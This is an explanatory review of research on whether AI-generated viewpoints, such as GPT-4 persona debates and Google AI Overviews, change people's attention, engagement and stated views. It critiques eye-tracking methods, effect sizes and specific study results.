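# Do AI-generated viewpoints change human judgment? Evidence from eye tracking, engagement and stated views

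## What counts as influence, and how gaze, engagement and stated views measure it

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write a good deal of what people read while making up their minds, including summaries above search results, arguments about public policy, product recommendations and replies to requests for advice. A synthetic viewpoint is any text written by an AI system that a person encounters while forming a judgment. Researchers in psychology, political science and human–computer interaction have run experiments on whether synthetic viewpoints change people's judgments. The answer depends heavily on what researchers count as a change and how they measure it.

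Suppose a school board asks parents whether it should ban TikTok at school. A mother with no firm opinion types the question into a search engine and, above the links, reads an AI-generated paragraph that leans toward a ban. She glances at one article, then tells the board she is "somewhat in favor." A week later she signs a petition for the ban. It is hard even for her to tell whether the paragraph influenced her, because nobody can observe what she would have done without it.

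The paragraph could have changed at least four things. It may have shifted her attention, so that she spent longer on the case for a ban than on the case against. It may have changed her stated view, the position she reports when the board asks. It may have changed her choice or action, here the signature. The fourth is her awareness of these effects, meaning whether she could tell, if asked, that the paragraph had influenced her.

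These measures can disagree, so relying on only one can mislead. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 1* (Hessels, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments on the old idea that a weapon draws a witness's eyes and so impairs the witness's memory of the person holding it. People who watched a slide show looked longer at the weapon than at a neutral object, but they remembered the person's appearance just as well. Their own accounts of where they had looked were not very accurate.

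### What an eye tracker records

People see fine detail only with the fovea, a small region of the retina, so they have to move their eyes to see different places clearly. In reading, the eye rests on one spot for about 200 to 250 milliseconds (a fixation), then jumps to the next in 20 to 40 milliseconds (a saccade), according to *Feedback beyond accuracy*. *Eye movements when viewing advertisements* reports that these jumps average seven to nine letters, that 10 to 15 percent of them go backward, and that readers fixate only about 70 percent of the words.

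A screen-based eye tracker is usually a bar below the monitor that holds a camera and infrared lamps. In the camera's image, the pupil is a dark disc, and a lamp's reflection on the cornea, the clear front of the eye, is a bright dot. When the eye turns, the disc and dot shift relative to each other. The software uses a formula to convert their relative position into a point on the screen. *Eye tracker calibration* explains that the participant looks at a series of markers in known positions so that the software can fit the formula to that person's eyes.

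Eye-tracker calibration is never perfect. In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) seated people 65 centimeters from a screen, recorded 120 gaze positions a second and accepted calibration errors of 0.5 to 0.8 degrees, which is normal for the equipment. At that distance, these errors are 6 to 9 millimeters on the screen, enough to mix up neighboring lines of text. Such recordings are fairly reliable for identifying which paragraph a person was reading, but much less reliable for identifying the word.

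Laboratories then sort the stream of positions into fixations and saccades, using different rules. In *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, Resulbegoviq, Hlebec and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 studies that recorded people's gaze on AI-made material. One team counted any pause of at least 60 milliseconds as a fixation, and another required 100. Only nine of the 23 studies clearly reported their method or threshold. Different rules can give different fixation counts for the same recording, so counts from different laboratories are not directly comparable.

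To connect fixations with content, researchers draw areas of interest, which are regions of the screen, and measure how much people look at each one. On a page of arguments, each argument can be one area, and its label can depend on the reader. An argument for the TikTok ban is attitude-consistent for a parent who already favored the ban and attitude-inconsistent for one who opposed it. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Experience*, used labels like these to calculate the share of each person's looking that went to the opposing side. Where researchers draw the borders can also change a study's conclusion. Hooge, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 6*, imagine two laboratories that test the same hypothesis on the same photograph of a face but reach different conclusions because they draw their boxes around the eyes and mouth differently.

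Most eye trackers also record pupil size. Pupils widen with mental effort, but their size is an unreliable measure of how hard someone is thinking. They react to mental activity after a delay of about 1.3 seconds, by which time the eyes have made several more fixations, and they respond mainly to brightness. They also widen with interest. In *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), readers rated political news articles as more work than lifestyle ones, yet their pupils were about the same size for both. One explanation the team offers is that curiosity about unfamiliar lifestyle topics widened the pupils as much as the harder political text did.

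### What a long look can mean

The case for inferring thought from gaze goes back to two assumptions by the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter, that the eye stays on a word for as long as the mind is working on it and that there is no real lag between eye and mind. This holds up fairly well for single words, since people look longer at long, rare or unexpected ones. But Just and Carpenter later loosened the claim even for single words, because a difficult word can also slow the reader down on the next one.

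The inference is much less reliable for whole arguments, because people can spend the same time on a passage for different reasons. An eye tracker might record 20 seconds on the paragraph about the ban for each of four parents. One finds it interesting. Another stumbled over a legal term and went back twice. A third thinks the paragraph is wrong and is looking for the flaw. The fourth is reading at her usual pace, and the paragraph is long.

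Of the factors that affect fixation time, only text length is easy to correct for. A reader who spends 250 milliseconds on each word will spend 20 seconds on an 80-word argument for a ban and 10 seconds on a 40-word argument against it. Raw fixation time makes it look as if she favored the argument for the ban two to one, while dividing by word count shows that she gave both sides the same time per word. This correction doesn't separate interest from difficulty or disagreement, and it introduces a small distortion because people tend to skim long texts and so spend less time on each word.

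Researchers often settle the ambiguity by habit. Resulbegoviq and colleagues point out that researchers studying subtitles or feedback have generally read longer and more frequent fixations as a sign of harder processing, while those studying advertising and visual design have sometimes read them as a sign of interest. Across the 23 studies, the review found no general pattern in how people look at AI-made content. When other evidence helped explain a long look, it pointed to difficulty, uncertainty or checking more often than to liking. This is a reason to be wary of claims that an AI-generated viewpoint "captured attention" when they are meant to show that it persuaded people.

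Gaze data are more useful for ruling out influence than for showing it. A fixation on an argument does not show that the reader took it in, because people in visual search experiments sometimes look at their target, move on, and come back to it later. But if a reader's eyes never came near the argument against the ban, we can say with some confidence, following Hooge and colleagues' reasoning, that she did not read it, so it cannot have persuaded her.

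### Engagement, observed and reported

"Engagement" has two different meanings in this literature. Behavioral engagement is what a person does with the content: which links she clicks, which AI personas (characters a language model plays) she picks for a debate, which suggestions she accepts from a writing assistant, what messages she sends to a chatbot, or how long she stays on a page (dwell time). Software can log all of this cheaply for large numbers of people.

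Engagement logs are hard to interpret. Someone may accept a suggested sentence because she agrees with it or because it saves typing. She may click no links because the summary bored her or because it told her everything she wanted to know. O'Brien, Cairns and Hall (2018), in *A practical approach to measuring user engagement*, note that a long time on a task can come from absorption or from being lost and frustrated. To tell the two apart, one researcher they cite deliberately slowed a search engine's results to frustrate some people for comparison, and recorded the electrical activity of their skin. Choices are more informative than reading time where the options amount to positions, as when a parent decides whether to sign a petition.

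Self-reported engagement is how absorbed or satisfied people say they were. O'Brien and colleagues' instrument for this is the User Engagement Scale, a questionnaire that researchers have used on search engines, news sites, online video and games. The original version had 31 statements, which its developer sorted into six dimensions. When O'Brien and colleagues reanalyzed the old data and added new answers from 344 people, four dimensions fitted better:

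- focused attention, or losing oneself and losing track of time;
- perceived usability, which covers frustration, confusion and effort;
- aesthetic appeal;
- reward, which covers whether the experience felt worthwhile and interesting.

The short form has three statements for each dimension, such as "I was absorbed in this experience," and respondents answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The three usability statements are complaints, so the researcher reverses those answers. For example, a 2 for "I found this confusing" becomes a 4. Suppose a reader gives 4, 3 and 4 for focused attention, 2, 1 and 2 for usability (reversed to 4, 5 and 4), 3 throughout for looks, and 4, 4 and 5 for reward. The total is 46, which divided by twelve gives an overall score of 3.8. O'Brien and colleagues decline to define a high score, because that depends on the product and on why people used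 it.

None of the statements is about whether the respondent believed what she read. A reader can be absorbed in a debate without changing her opinion, and a dull paragraph may change it. The scale also has a mixed record against other measures. In one study, people rated two versions of the same web pages, one of which the researchers had made unattractive, but responses to the aesthetic statements did not reflect the difference. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the choice of websites contributed to this result. Allawati and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 36 people after a series of searches and found no significant link between their scores and where or how long they had looked.

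### Stated views and fair comparisons

The most direct way to find out whether an opinion has changed is to ask for it twice. Shi and colleagues had participants rate their position on a question such as whether humans should colonize space, before and after they explored the topic, on a five-point scale from very supportive to very opposed. The scale is simple but coarse, so a person can become much less sure of a position and still choose the same rating. Someone who starts at "very supportive" also has no room to move further in that direction.

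A change between the two ratings does not by itself show influence, because people reconsider when they see a question again, and some of them ticked the first box carelessly. Researchers therefore add a control group. Suppose that parents who read the machine-written paragraph move from an average of 3.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale, and parents who read something unrelated move from 3.0 to 3.1. The estimated effect of the paragraph is the difference between those changes, 0.3 of a point. This comparison is fair only if the groups are alike at the start, and the best way to make them alike is to assign participants at random. Random assignment balances the traits researchers thought to measure, such as age and politics, as well as those they didn't, at least on average and in large groups.

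The question an experiment answers also depends on what the control group reads. If the control group reads nothing, the experiment shows whether the AI-generated viewpoint has any effect. To learn whether it matters that a machine produced it, researchers need to compare it with a person's text on the same subject. Resulbegoviq and colleagues found both kinds of comparison, along with others, among their 23 studies and chose not to pool them into a single "AI effect." That seems right, because a machine-written argument may well move people, but no more than a person's argument would.

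In a within-subjects design, each participant goes through every condition and serves as her own comparison. This suits eye tracking because some people read twice as fast as others, and the design removes that difference from the comparison. Sixteen of the 23 studies used it. Its drawback is that one condition can affect the next through tiredness, practice or something the participant has learned. Shi and colleagues, whose participants all used two systems, randomized the order of the systems and found no sign that it affected the change in views. Prajod and colleagues compared articles with and without a label about AI use. Readers who have seen such a label know what the study is about, so the team always showed the unlabeled articles first. Different readers saw different kinds of label, which makes the design mixed. Comparisons between the two kinds of label are not confounded by order,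 but a difference between labeled and unlabeled articles could reflect the effects of an hour of reading as well as the label.

Participants may also state the views they think the researcher wants to hear. Cues that reveal what the researcher hopes to find are usually called demand characteristics, and *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the well-known limits of ratings. When participants rate their view, read an argument and rate their view again, most can guess that the argument is meant to change their view. Some will go along with it, and others will resist to show that they are not easily led, so the bias can run in either direction. An ordinary control group does not fully solve this, because participants who read about an unrelated topic, such as gardening, have no such aim to guess. Researchers can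 help reduce the bias by hiding the purpose among other questions, asking again weeks later, or measuring something participants do outside the questionnaire.

Gaze is harder to fake for an hour, but being observed can still affect it. In pilot sessions, Allawati and colleagues noticed that people took longer over the tasks when the researcher stayed in the room, so she left during later sessions.

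Awareness of influence is the hardest of the four to measure, because people asked whether a text affected them may not know. Six of Prajod and colleagues' 40 readers said afterward that in at least one session they had not noticed or read the label at the top of the article, though the instructions had told them to read it. If people can miss a label they were told to read, their reports of whether a paragraph changed their opinion are weak evidence. A better test is to measure how far readers' views shifted relative to a control group, and compare that with how many readers say their views shifted.

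### How big an effect is, and how many people it takes to see one

Experiments use different scales, so researchers often convert results into a common unit such as Cohen's d. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around the average. If people who read an AI-generated viewpoint average 56 on a 100-point scale of support, the control group averages 52, and the standard deviation is 20, then d is 4 divided by 20, or 0.2, which is a small effect by convention. About 58 percent of the readers would score above the control group's average, compared with 50 percent if the text had no effect.

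The effect size d is a difference between means divided by a standard deviation, so readers need to check which standard deviation was used. *Saccade length consistency during reading and shape-scanning* reports average fixations of 219 milliseconds when people read and 232 when they scanned rows of shapes. Individual fixations have a standard deviation of around 125 milliseconds, which makes the 13-millisecond difference a d of about 0.1. The paper reports 0.57 because it takes the difference between the two tasks for each person and divides by how much that difference varies across people. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, so a d from a within-subjects gaze study should not be ranked directly against a d from an opinion survey.

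The natural unit for choices is the percentage point. If 40 percent of the control group sign the petition and 46 percent of the readers do, the shift is 6 percentage points. The same shift is a relative increase of 15 percent, which sounds larger. Both are net figures, so they could mean that six in every hundred parents were persuaded to support the ban, or that ten were persuaded while four others turned against it.

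An interaction is a difference between effects. Suppose the paragraph moves parents who know little about the subject by 8 points and well-informed parents by 2. The effect depends on knowledge, and the interaction is 6 points. Many of the more interesting claims about synthetic viewpoints are about interactions, which are harder to detect. Each of the two estimated effects has its own error, and the errors add up, so detecting an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting a simple effect of the same size.

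Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that is really there, and researchers usually aim for 80 percent. To reach that level when comparing two separate groups, a study needs roughly 16 divided by d squared people in each group, where d is the effect size. That means 25 people per group for a large effect of 0.8, 400 for an effect of 0.2, and 1,600 for an effect of 0.1. The 6-point effect in the petition example would require a little over 1,000 per group.

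Laboratory gaze studies have far fewer participants. Resulbegoviq and colleagues counted between 10 and 82 people per study across 23 studies, with a median of 30 and a total of 778, which is fewer than in many single online survey experiments. The samples are small because someone has to bring each participant to the machine, calibrate it and sit through the session, which took 75 to 105 minutes in Shi and colleagues' study. Some recordings then turn out to be unusable. Participants in an online attitude experiment need only a browser and a few minutes, so researchers can recruit thousands, but they don't know what any of them actually looked at. Tracking gaze through participants' own webcams is a compromise, but it loses data. A study of subtitles that tried it had to drop 25 of 107 people.

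Gaze researchers recover some statistical power by taking many measurements from each person. Prajod and colleagues report significant differences, with d between 0.34 and 0.46, from only 30 readers split between two kinds of label. Effects of that size would not normally be distinguishable from chance with about 15 people per group. They could be here because everyone read eight labeled articles. But someone who reads slowly will tend to read all eight slowly, so an analysis that treats those eight measurements as independent will make the result look more certain than it should.

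Small samples also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 15 people in each group and one score per person, an observed difference must reach about three-quarters of a standard deviation to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations, most such studies will miss it, and the few that detect it will report an effect more than three times too large. A sample may therefore be large enough for one measure in an experiment and too small for another. A change in layout or wording can have a large effect on where people look, and a few dozen participants may be enough to show it. But a few minutes of reading will probably shift opinions on abortion or taxes only a little, if at all. So when a gaze study with 30 or 40 people finds no change in stated views, it rules out a large shift but provides very little evidence about a small one.

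## An eye-tracking experiment on debates between AI personas

People tend to seek out, read and believe what agrees with their existing views, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. Designers of search tools have tried to counter it by putting the opposing case on the same page. Language models allow a livelier approach, in which one model plays several characters who argue with each other while the reader watches. Shi and colleagues, at the University of Texas at Austin, tested whether such a debate gets people to look longer at arguments they disagree with, and whether it moves them away from their original views. The September 2025 version of their paper found no advantage for the debate on either measure.

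### Two ways to show both sides

The team compared the debate with ArgumentSearch, an existing tool that finds articles on the web and sorts passages from them into two columns, for and against. This is a demanding comparison because ArgumentSearch already follows designers' advice for countering confirmation bias, while an ordinary search engine or chatbot can give slanted answers to a slanted question. A debate that does no better than ArgumentSearch might still do better than an ordinary search, which the experiment did not include.

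The debate system ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model then among the strongest available. When the user enters a topic, the model proposes a set of personas, each with a job title, a short description and an emoji. The prompt instructs the model to describe each persona's background but not its stance. Users can edit, delete or add personas before the debate starts. Each persona then makes one argument per round, in at most 200 words with bullet points. The model receives the transcript of the debate so far, so the personas can answer one another. Users can ask for another round, swap personas between rounds, and bookmark arguments with a thumbs up or down.

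Shi and colleagues had planned to let the personas search the web, but dropped this feature after a pilot study in which the searches delayed replies enough to distort the gaze recordings. Participants therefore compared passages that linked to real articles with fluent arguments that had no sources. The two systems also differed in layout, length, who wrote the text and who chose the voices, so even a clear difference in results would not have shown that the debate format was responsible.

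### One trial, from question to answer

Forty people between 18 and 34, most of them students, took part for a $30 gift card. Each explored eight yes-or-no questions, four with each system. The questions were about animal testing, colonizing space, vaping by minors, abortion, corporate income tax, universal basic income, banning TikTok at school, and whether violent video games contribute to youth violence.

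A student who gets the TikTok question in the debate system, for example, first reports how familiar she is with the topic, where she stands on a ban (say, somewhat in favor) and how confident she is. She then picks her personas. (One real participant chose teachers, students and administrators for this question because a ban would affect them directly.) She reads the debate for as many rounds as she likes within the session while the eye tracker records her gaze, then reports her stance and confidence again. After all eight questions, she fills in a questionnaire on how strongly she tends to favor information that confirms her views, and an interviewer asks her how she used the two systems.

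To measure confirmation bias from the eye-tracking recordings, the researchers had to know which side each piece of text supported. ArgumentSearch already separates the sides into columns. For the debates, the researchers labeled each persona's argument by hand and left out neutral personas. They kept only fixations lasting 100 to 2,000 milliseconds and corrected for text length. One participant's recording was unusable, which left 39 people and 312 trials.

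### What the attention ratio leaves out

The main gaze measure is the share of a person's looking that went to the opposing side, adjusted for the number of personas on each side:

attention ratio = D / (D + A)

D is the fixation time on disagreeing personas divided by the number of disagreeing personas, and A is the same for agreeing personas. A ratio above 0.5 means that the reader spent more time on the average disagreeing persona than on the average agreeing one. The team also calculated the ratio from the number of fixations instead of their duration.

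Suppose the student spends 30 seconds on three personas who favor the ban and 24 seconds on two who oppose it. She averages 10 seconds per persona who agrees with her and 12 per persona who disagrees, so her ratio is 12 / (12 + 10), or 0.55. By this measure her reading leaned toward the opposing side, although she spent 30 of her 54 seconds on personas who agreed with her.

The adjustment is needed because ArgumentSearch gives both sides equal space, so an uncorrected debate with three allies and two opponents would not be comparable to it. But choosing personas who agree with you is one of the main ways to act on confirmation bias, and the adjustment removes the effect of that choice from the score. A student who picks five allies and one opponent and reads each for ten seconds gets a balanced score of 0.5.

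The team also excluded trials with a ratio of exactly 0 or 1, in which participants had picked personas from only one side and so had nothing from the other side to look at. This makes the comparison with ArgumentSearch cleaner but discards the most one-sided reading in the experiment. The team dropped trials by people who started out neutral as well, because neither side is "opposing" for them. Together these exclusions removed 87 of the 312 trials and two more participants. The remaining 225 trials show only how people who had picked personas from both sides divided their time between the average persona on their own side and the average persona on the opposing side.

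### How the team scored a change of mind

The belief-change score multiplies the distance a person moved by how sure she was:

belief change = (steps moved away from the original side) × (average of confidence before and after)

Stance is measured on the five-point scale, and confidence from 1 to 5. Suppose the student goes from very supportive of the ban to somewhat supportive, and her confidence falls from 4 to 3. She has moved one step with an average confidence of 3.5, so she scores 3.5. If she had moved from somewhat to very supportive with the same confidence, she would have scored minus 3.5.

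Under this formula, a participant whose confidence falls from 5 to 1 but who ticks the same stance scores zero, though many people would call that a change of mind. A one-step change in stance by a very confident person counts five times as much as one by a very unconfident person, so a few confident people can shift the average a lot.

The paper's main text describes a scale of five stances, but the questionnaire in its appendix lists only three: supportive, neutral or undecided, and opposed. If participants saw the three-option version, anyone who began on one side could only keep that stance or move away from it, and the average score could not have been negative, whatever they read.

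### No advantage for the debate

The average attention ratio, based on fixation time, was 0.524 with the debate system and 0.545 with the retrieval tool. This means that for every 10 seconds participants looked at an agreeing persona or passage, they looked at an opposing one for about 11 seconds in the debate and 12 seconds in the retrieval tool. The ratios based on fixation counts were almost the same, at 0.526 and 0.547. Average belief change was 0.40 with the debate and 0.47 with retrieval. None of these differences is statistically significant, and all are in the opposite direction to what the researchers predicted. The p-values are as high as .83 for fixation time and .61 for belief change because the researchers used one-tailed tests, which can only detect an advantage for the debate.

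The null result for attention is more informative than the one for belief change. The reported statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.06 to +0.02 for the difference in fixation-time ratio, so the debate is unlikely to have raised attention to opponents, on this measure, by more than about two percentage points. For belief change, the interval is about −0.56 to +0.42, compared with an average change of 0.47 for the retrieval tool. With 37 participants, the study could not rule out that the debate nearly doubled belief change or eliminated it.

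The caption of the paper's table of averages states that participants gave more attention to attitude-consistent content, but Shi and colleagues explain in their methods that gaze ratios above 0.5 mean more attention to attitude-inconsistent content. They also write that most attention in the debates went to agreeing arguments. That may well be true of total reading time, since participants picked more personas who agreed with them than personas who disagreed, but the published ratios cannot show it because they are adjusted for the number of personas.

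The positive belief-change scores also don't show that either system persuaded anybody. The median score was zero for both. If confidence averaged around 3.5, scores of 0.40 and 0.47 amount to a net move of one step in about one trial in eight. Some of that movement would happen even if participants read nothing, and the experiment had no control group to measure how much.

A preliminary check, rather than the main analysis, suggests that the two systems did affect stated views differently. To look for order effects, Shi and colleagues took the plain difference between each person's stance before and after, including people who started neutral. The two systems differed clearly on this measure (p = .0015), which shows whether people became more supportive of the proposal or more opposed to it, whichever side they began on. If the personas argued more forcefully for a TikTok ban than the retrieved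 articles did, supporters would become more supportive and opponents would waver. Everyone would move toward the ban, but the supporters' shift would be negative on the belief-change score and the opponents' positive, so the two could cancel out. The paper doesn't report which system moved people in which direction, or by how much. That would be at least as relevant to whether AI-generated viewpoints change judgment as whether they reduce confirmation bias.

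The team also tested whether people who looked more at the opposing side changed their minds more. In the retrieval tool, a ratio ten points higher went with a belief-change score about 0.38 higher (p = .083). In the debate, it went with a score about 0.22 lower. The evidence for a difference between the two slopes (p = .071) is too weak to establish that looking matters less in a debate, but the debate result doesn't support the idea that getting someone to look at an opposing persona does much to persuade them.

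### Why people look longer at the other side

Shi and colleagues take ratios slightly above 0.5 as some support for the assumption that people naturally engage with opposing content when a system presents both sides. But a student who supports a ban may also dwell on the case against it because they are looking for objections. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) proposed that people more or less accept arguments that fit their beliefs, but deliberately search their memory for material to undermine those that don't, which takes time. In their first experiment, 54 students read short arguments on both sides of seven issues, such as the death penalty, and rated the strength of each while a computer timed them. Across two experiments, people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, produced more objections to them and judged them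 weaker.

Eye tracking has since shown a similar difference between what people look at and what they remember. Maier, Richter and Britt (2018), in *Cognitive processes underlying the text-belief consistency effect*, gave 41 university students texts for and against common positions on global warming and vaccination. Students with strong beliefs spent longer rereading words within a sentence when it contradicted their beliefs, about 65 milliseconds per word compared with 57 otherwise. Students with weaker beliefs showed no such difference. Yet in essays written afterward, the students included an average of 2.6 arguments for their own side and 1.6 for the other.

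Maier and colleagues also varied the order of the texts, which is relevant here because debates alternate between sides. When students read both texts from one side before the other, their essays contained 3.0 arguments for their own side and 1.6 against it. When the sides alternated, the figures were 2.3 and 1.6. Alternation made the essays more balanced almost entirely because students wrote down fewer arguments they agreed with. Shi and colleagues did not test what their participants remembered, so it is unclear whether the persona debates had a similar effect.

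Other readers look longer at their own side. In *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts*, Ban, Mahmud and Osman (2026) had 57 students at a Chinese college read a page with the case for the safety of genetically modified food on the left and the case against it on the right. The students spent 35.7 percent of their viewing time on the side they already favored, 29.3 percent on the other side, and the rest on an introduction and other parts of the page. By Shi and colleagues' formula, that is a ratio of about 0.45. Students who looked more at their own side also listed more arguments for it afterward, a strong correlation of 0.78. *Are you always ignoring attitude-challenging messages?*, an eye-tracking study of Chinese readers browsing news they had little stake in, found that agreement with prior attitudes was not the main factor in what they read. Because results vary this much,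 an average of 0.52 or 0.55 from one group of American students is weak evidence of a general reading habit.

Some researchers hope to separate these kinds of looking by also recording brain activity. In *Escaping the Filter Bubble*, Krämer, Hienert and colleagues (2026) had people wear electrodes while reading German news about immigration, then asked how far they agreed with the sentences they had looked at longest. Brain waves in one frequency band seemed stronger for sentences they agreed with. But only five participants had usable data, and the 95 percent interval for the difference included zero, so the method is still a proposal.

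### Choosing who gets to speak

Confirmation bias is easiest to see in participants' choice of personas, which the debate system also logged. On average, they chose 0.91 fewer personas who opposed their view than personas who shared it (p = .0018). Participants who chose a larger share of opponents also changed their minds more (correlation 0.38, p < .001) and gave each opponent slightly more of their reading time (correlation 0.20). Shi and colleagues conclude that participants used their freedom of choice to avoid challenging views, and that this helps explain why the debate did no better than the retrieval tool.

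Participants chose whom to hear, so the correlation of 0.38 does not show that hearing from opponents changed anyone's mind. A student who already has doubts about a TikTok ban is more likely to invite a critic of the ban, and also more likely to end up less supportive, even if the critic's arguments have no effect on her. One participant described looking for opposing personas "in the hopes that it would maybe change my mind." Someone with that hope differs from other participants before the debate begins. To measure the opponents' effect, researchers would have to assign the panels at random, so that some supporters of a ban face one critic and others face three.

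The evidence that participants preferred allies is also weaker than it looks. They saw each persona's job title and background but not its position, so at first they had to guess which side it would take. They were also choosing from personas that GPT-4 had generated. If a model lists the key voices on whether vaping should be legal for minors, it will probably include a doctor, a parent and a teacher who all oppose it. Most students presumably oppose it too, so they would end up with a panel of allies without having avoided anyone. One participant recalled having to keep generating personas until one with an opposing view appeared, which suggests that opponents were sometimes scarce. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they had not checked the system for biases of this kind. Logging the positions offered as well as those chosen would help separate the user's preference from the model's selection.

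### The claimed benefit for people prone to bias

In their abstract, Shi and colleagues report one success for the debate system, a "buffering effect" on people with a strong tendency toward confirmation bias. They used the questionnaire to divide participants into low, medium and high tendency. When using the retrieval tool, people with a stronger tendency looked less at the opposing side (p = .011). This relationship seemed to disappear in the debate system, and the researchers infer that the debate helped the people who needed it most.

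The evidence for this is the interaction between system and tendency, which isn't significant at the usual .05 level (p = .085 for fixation duration and .150 for fixation counts). The team also used both gaze measures to test whether the systems differed in the role of topic familiarity and in the link between gaze and belief change. None of the six interactions was significant. With several tests, it is unremarkable for one or two to come close by chance.

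The paper also makes the debate system look worse, and the buffering more dramatic, than the statistical model implies. The model adds up several coefficients to get a number x, then converts x into an attention ratio with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−x). For fixation duration, the starting value, or intercept, is 0.435, which converts to a ratio of 0.61. Switching to the debate system adds −0.345. Shi and colleagues convert this coefficient by itself and present the result, 0.41, as the lower proportion that follows from the switch. But the two numbers have to be added before the conversion, which gives a sum of 0.090 and a ratio of 0.52. The model therefore does not imply that attention in the debate shifted toward agreeing content.

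Even these ratios describe someone with a tendency score of zero. If the three levels are coded 1, 2 and 3, which reproduces the paper's average effect of minus two percentage points, no such person took part. With that coding, the model predicts the following ratios for the people who did:

| Tendency toward confirmation bias | Retrieval tool | Debate system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.575 | 0.523 | −0.053 |
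| Medium | 0.543 | 0.523 | −0.020 |
| High | 0.510 | 0.523 | +0.013 |

The retrieval column falls and the debate column stays flat. For people with a high tendency, the predicted gain from the debate is 1.3 percentage points, or about half a second in every 40 seconds of reading. The larger change is among people with a low tendency, who gave opponents about five points less attention in the debate than in the retrieval tool. If the pattern is real, "buffering" overstates the benefit, because the debate evened people out mostly by lowering the ratios of those who had been reading the other side most. Shi and colleagues report a benefit of about three points for people with a high tendency, but that figure is the difference between the two columns' slopes, not an increase in anyone's attention.

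### What participants said about the two systems

In the interviews, many participants said they had deliberately tried to be fair. One tried to pick equal numbers of supporters and opponents. Another, using ArgumentSearch, read across the columns and compared each argument with its counterpart. Some said they looked mainly for opponents when they felt strongly about a topic. In the logs, however, allies outnumbered opponents by nearly one per debate. Perhaps the people who balanced their panels were the most eager to talk about it, or the supply of opponents limited their choices. Participants may also have wanted to seem open-minded to a researcher who had just spent an hour tracking their eyes over both sides of eight controversies.

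Participants generally found the retrieval tool more credible because it led them to articles and often to academic research, but they didn't necessarily find it more persuasive. One participant called the material trustworthy but doubted that it would affect their opinion. Others found the documents hard to get through in the time available because they were long and full of unfamiliar terms. The debates were easier to read, and people liked the bullet points and the sense of hearing from someone with a stake in the matter, even though they knew the personas were AI-generated. One was pleased when a persona representing a cosmetics company contradicted itself on animal testing, since a real representative might do the same. Another gave up their original position on animal testing after a debate raised technological alternatives they had not considered.

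Shi and colleagues use these comments to explain why the attention ratio was slightly higher in the retrieval tool. They suggest that dense academic text takes more effort, so people looked longer at the opposing side. But the difference may be due to chance, and the agreeing articles were academic too. Density that slowed reading equally on both sides would not change the ratio, so the explanation works only if people struggle more with hard text when they disagree with it. *The Effects of Confirmation Bias and Readability on Relevance Assessment* (Shi and Gwizdka, 2025) reports preliminary signs that readability and confirmation bias interact in how people engage with documents, but the persona experiment did not measure how readable its texts were.

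Participants most often complained that the debates were vague and repetitive. They wanted specifics and solutions, and found that later rounds mostly restated the earlier ones. In response, one participant brought in different personas, hoping to hear something new. People can therefore choose a persona out of boredom as well as agreement, and counting the allies and opponents in the logs does not separate these reasons.

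## AI summaries at the top of search results

Participants in the persona debates chose which voices to hear, but a search summary appears whether or not the reader wants one. In 2024 Google began putting AI-written paragraphs, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results, so a parent who looks up the TikTok ban may read an AI's account of the dispute before seeing any links. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) followed the browsing of 900 American adults through March 2025. About 18 percent of their Google searches produced an overview, and long queries and questions were the most likely to do so.

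Allawati and colleagues recorded where people look on a results page with an AI summary at the top. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, asked people about their opinions. Neither experiment measured both gaze and opinions.

### Where people look

The 36 participants in the gaze study, mostly young and all with university degrees, each did ten short search tasks. In one, they read a scenario in which they give regularly to charity, worry that they give less than others, and want to know what the average American donates. They then clicked through to a copy of a Google results page for a query the researchers had already typed. The page had an AI overview above ten links, which participants could open, and there was no time limit.

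On an average page, participants looked at the overview for 27.3 seconds and at all ten links together for 14.8 seconds, even though the links took up 2.7 times as much space and had 2.8 times as many words. After correcting for length, Allawati and colleagues calculated 170 milliseconds per word for the overview and 34 for the links. A reader who fixates on 70 percent of the words for 200 to 250 milliseconds each spends 140 to 175 milliseconds per word. So the average participant looked at the overview for about as long as it takes to read it once, and at the links for about a fifth of the time needed to read them once. Participants varied a lot, so some must have skimmed the overview and others reread parts of it.

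The correction counts every word in a region, including those nobody looked at. The links averaged only 34 milliseconds per word because people read some and ignored others, not because they read five times faster. Participants spent about 100 milliseconds per word on the first link and about 48 on the fifth, and only 25 of the 36 looked at the tenth.

Dividing by word count doesn't correct for position. The overview was always at the top, and people have long looked most at the top left of a results page, whatever is there. Without scrolling, participants could see only about 44 percent of each page, and they looked at that part four times as long as at everything below it. The researchers never showed the same page without its overview or with the overview lower down, so they can't separate the attraction of the summary from the advantage of its position. An overview also differs from a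 link in format, because it gives an answer rather than a sample of a page that the reader would still have to open.

Allawati and colleagues cite Buscher and colleagues (2010), who found that when advertisements came first, people looked most at the first ordinary result below them. The top position is evidently not enough by itself to draw the most attention. Wu and colleagues (2020) tested pages with a single direct answer above the links, and participants spent 50 percent of their looking time on that answer, compared with 59 percent for the AI overviews. The participants and page designs differed, so the nine-point gap may mean little. Most of the attraction seems to come from having an answer at the top, and less from anything special about AI text. The first link's share of looking time was 31 percent on pages with only links, 20 percent under a direct answer and 9 percent under an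 AI overview.

The kind of question may also matter. When the task was to recall a fact, participants spent 32.9 seconds on the overview and 13.5 on the links. When it called for understanding, they spent 25.9 and 18.5 seconds, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Forming a view on a school policy is presumably closer to the second kind of task. But participants still spent clearly more time on the overview than on the links in tasks that called for analysis, so the gap did not simply shrink as the questions got harder.

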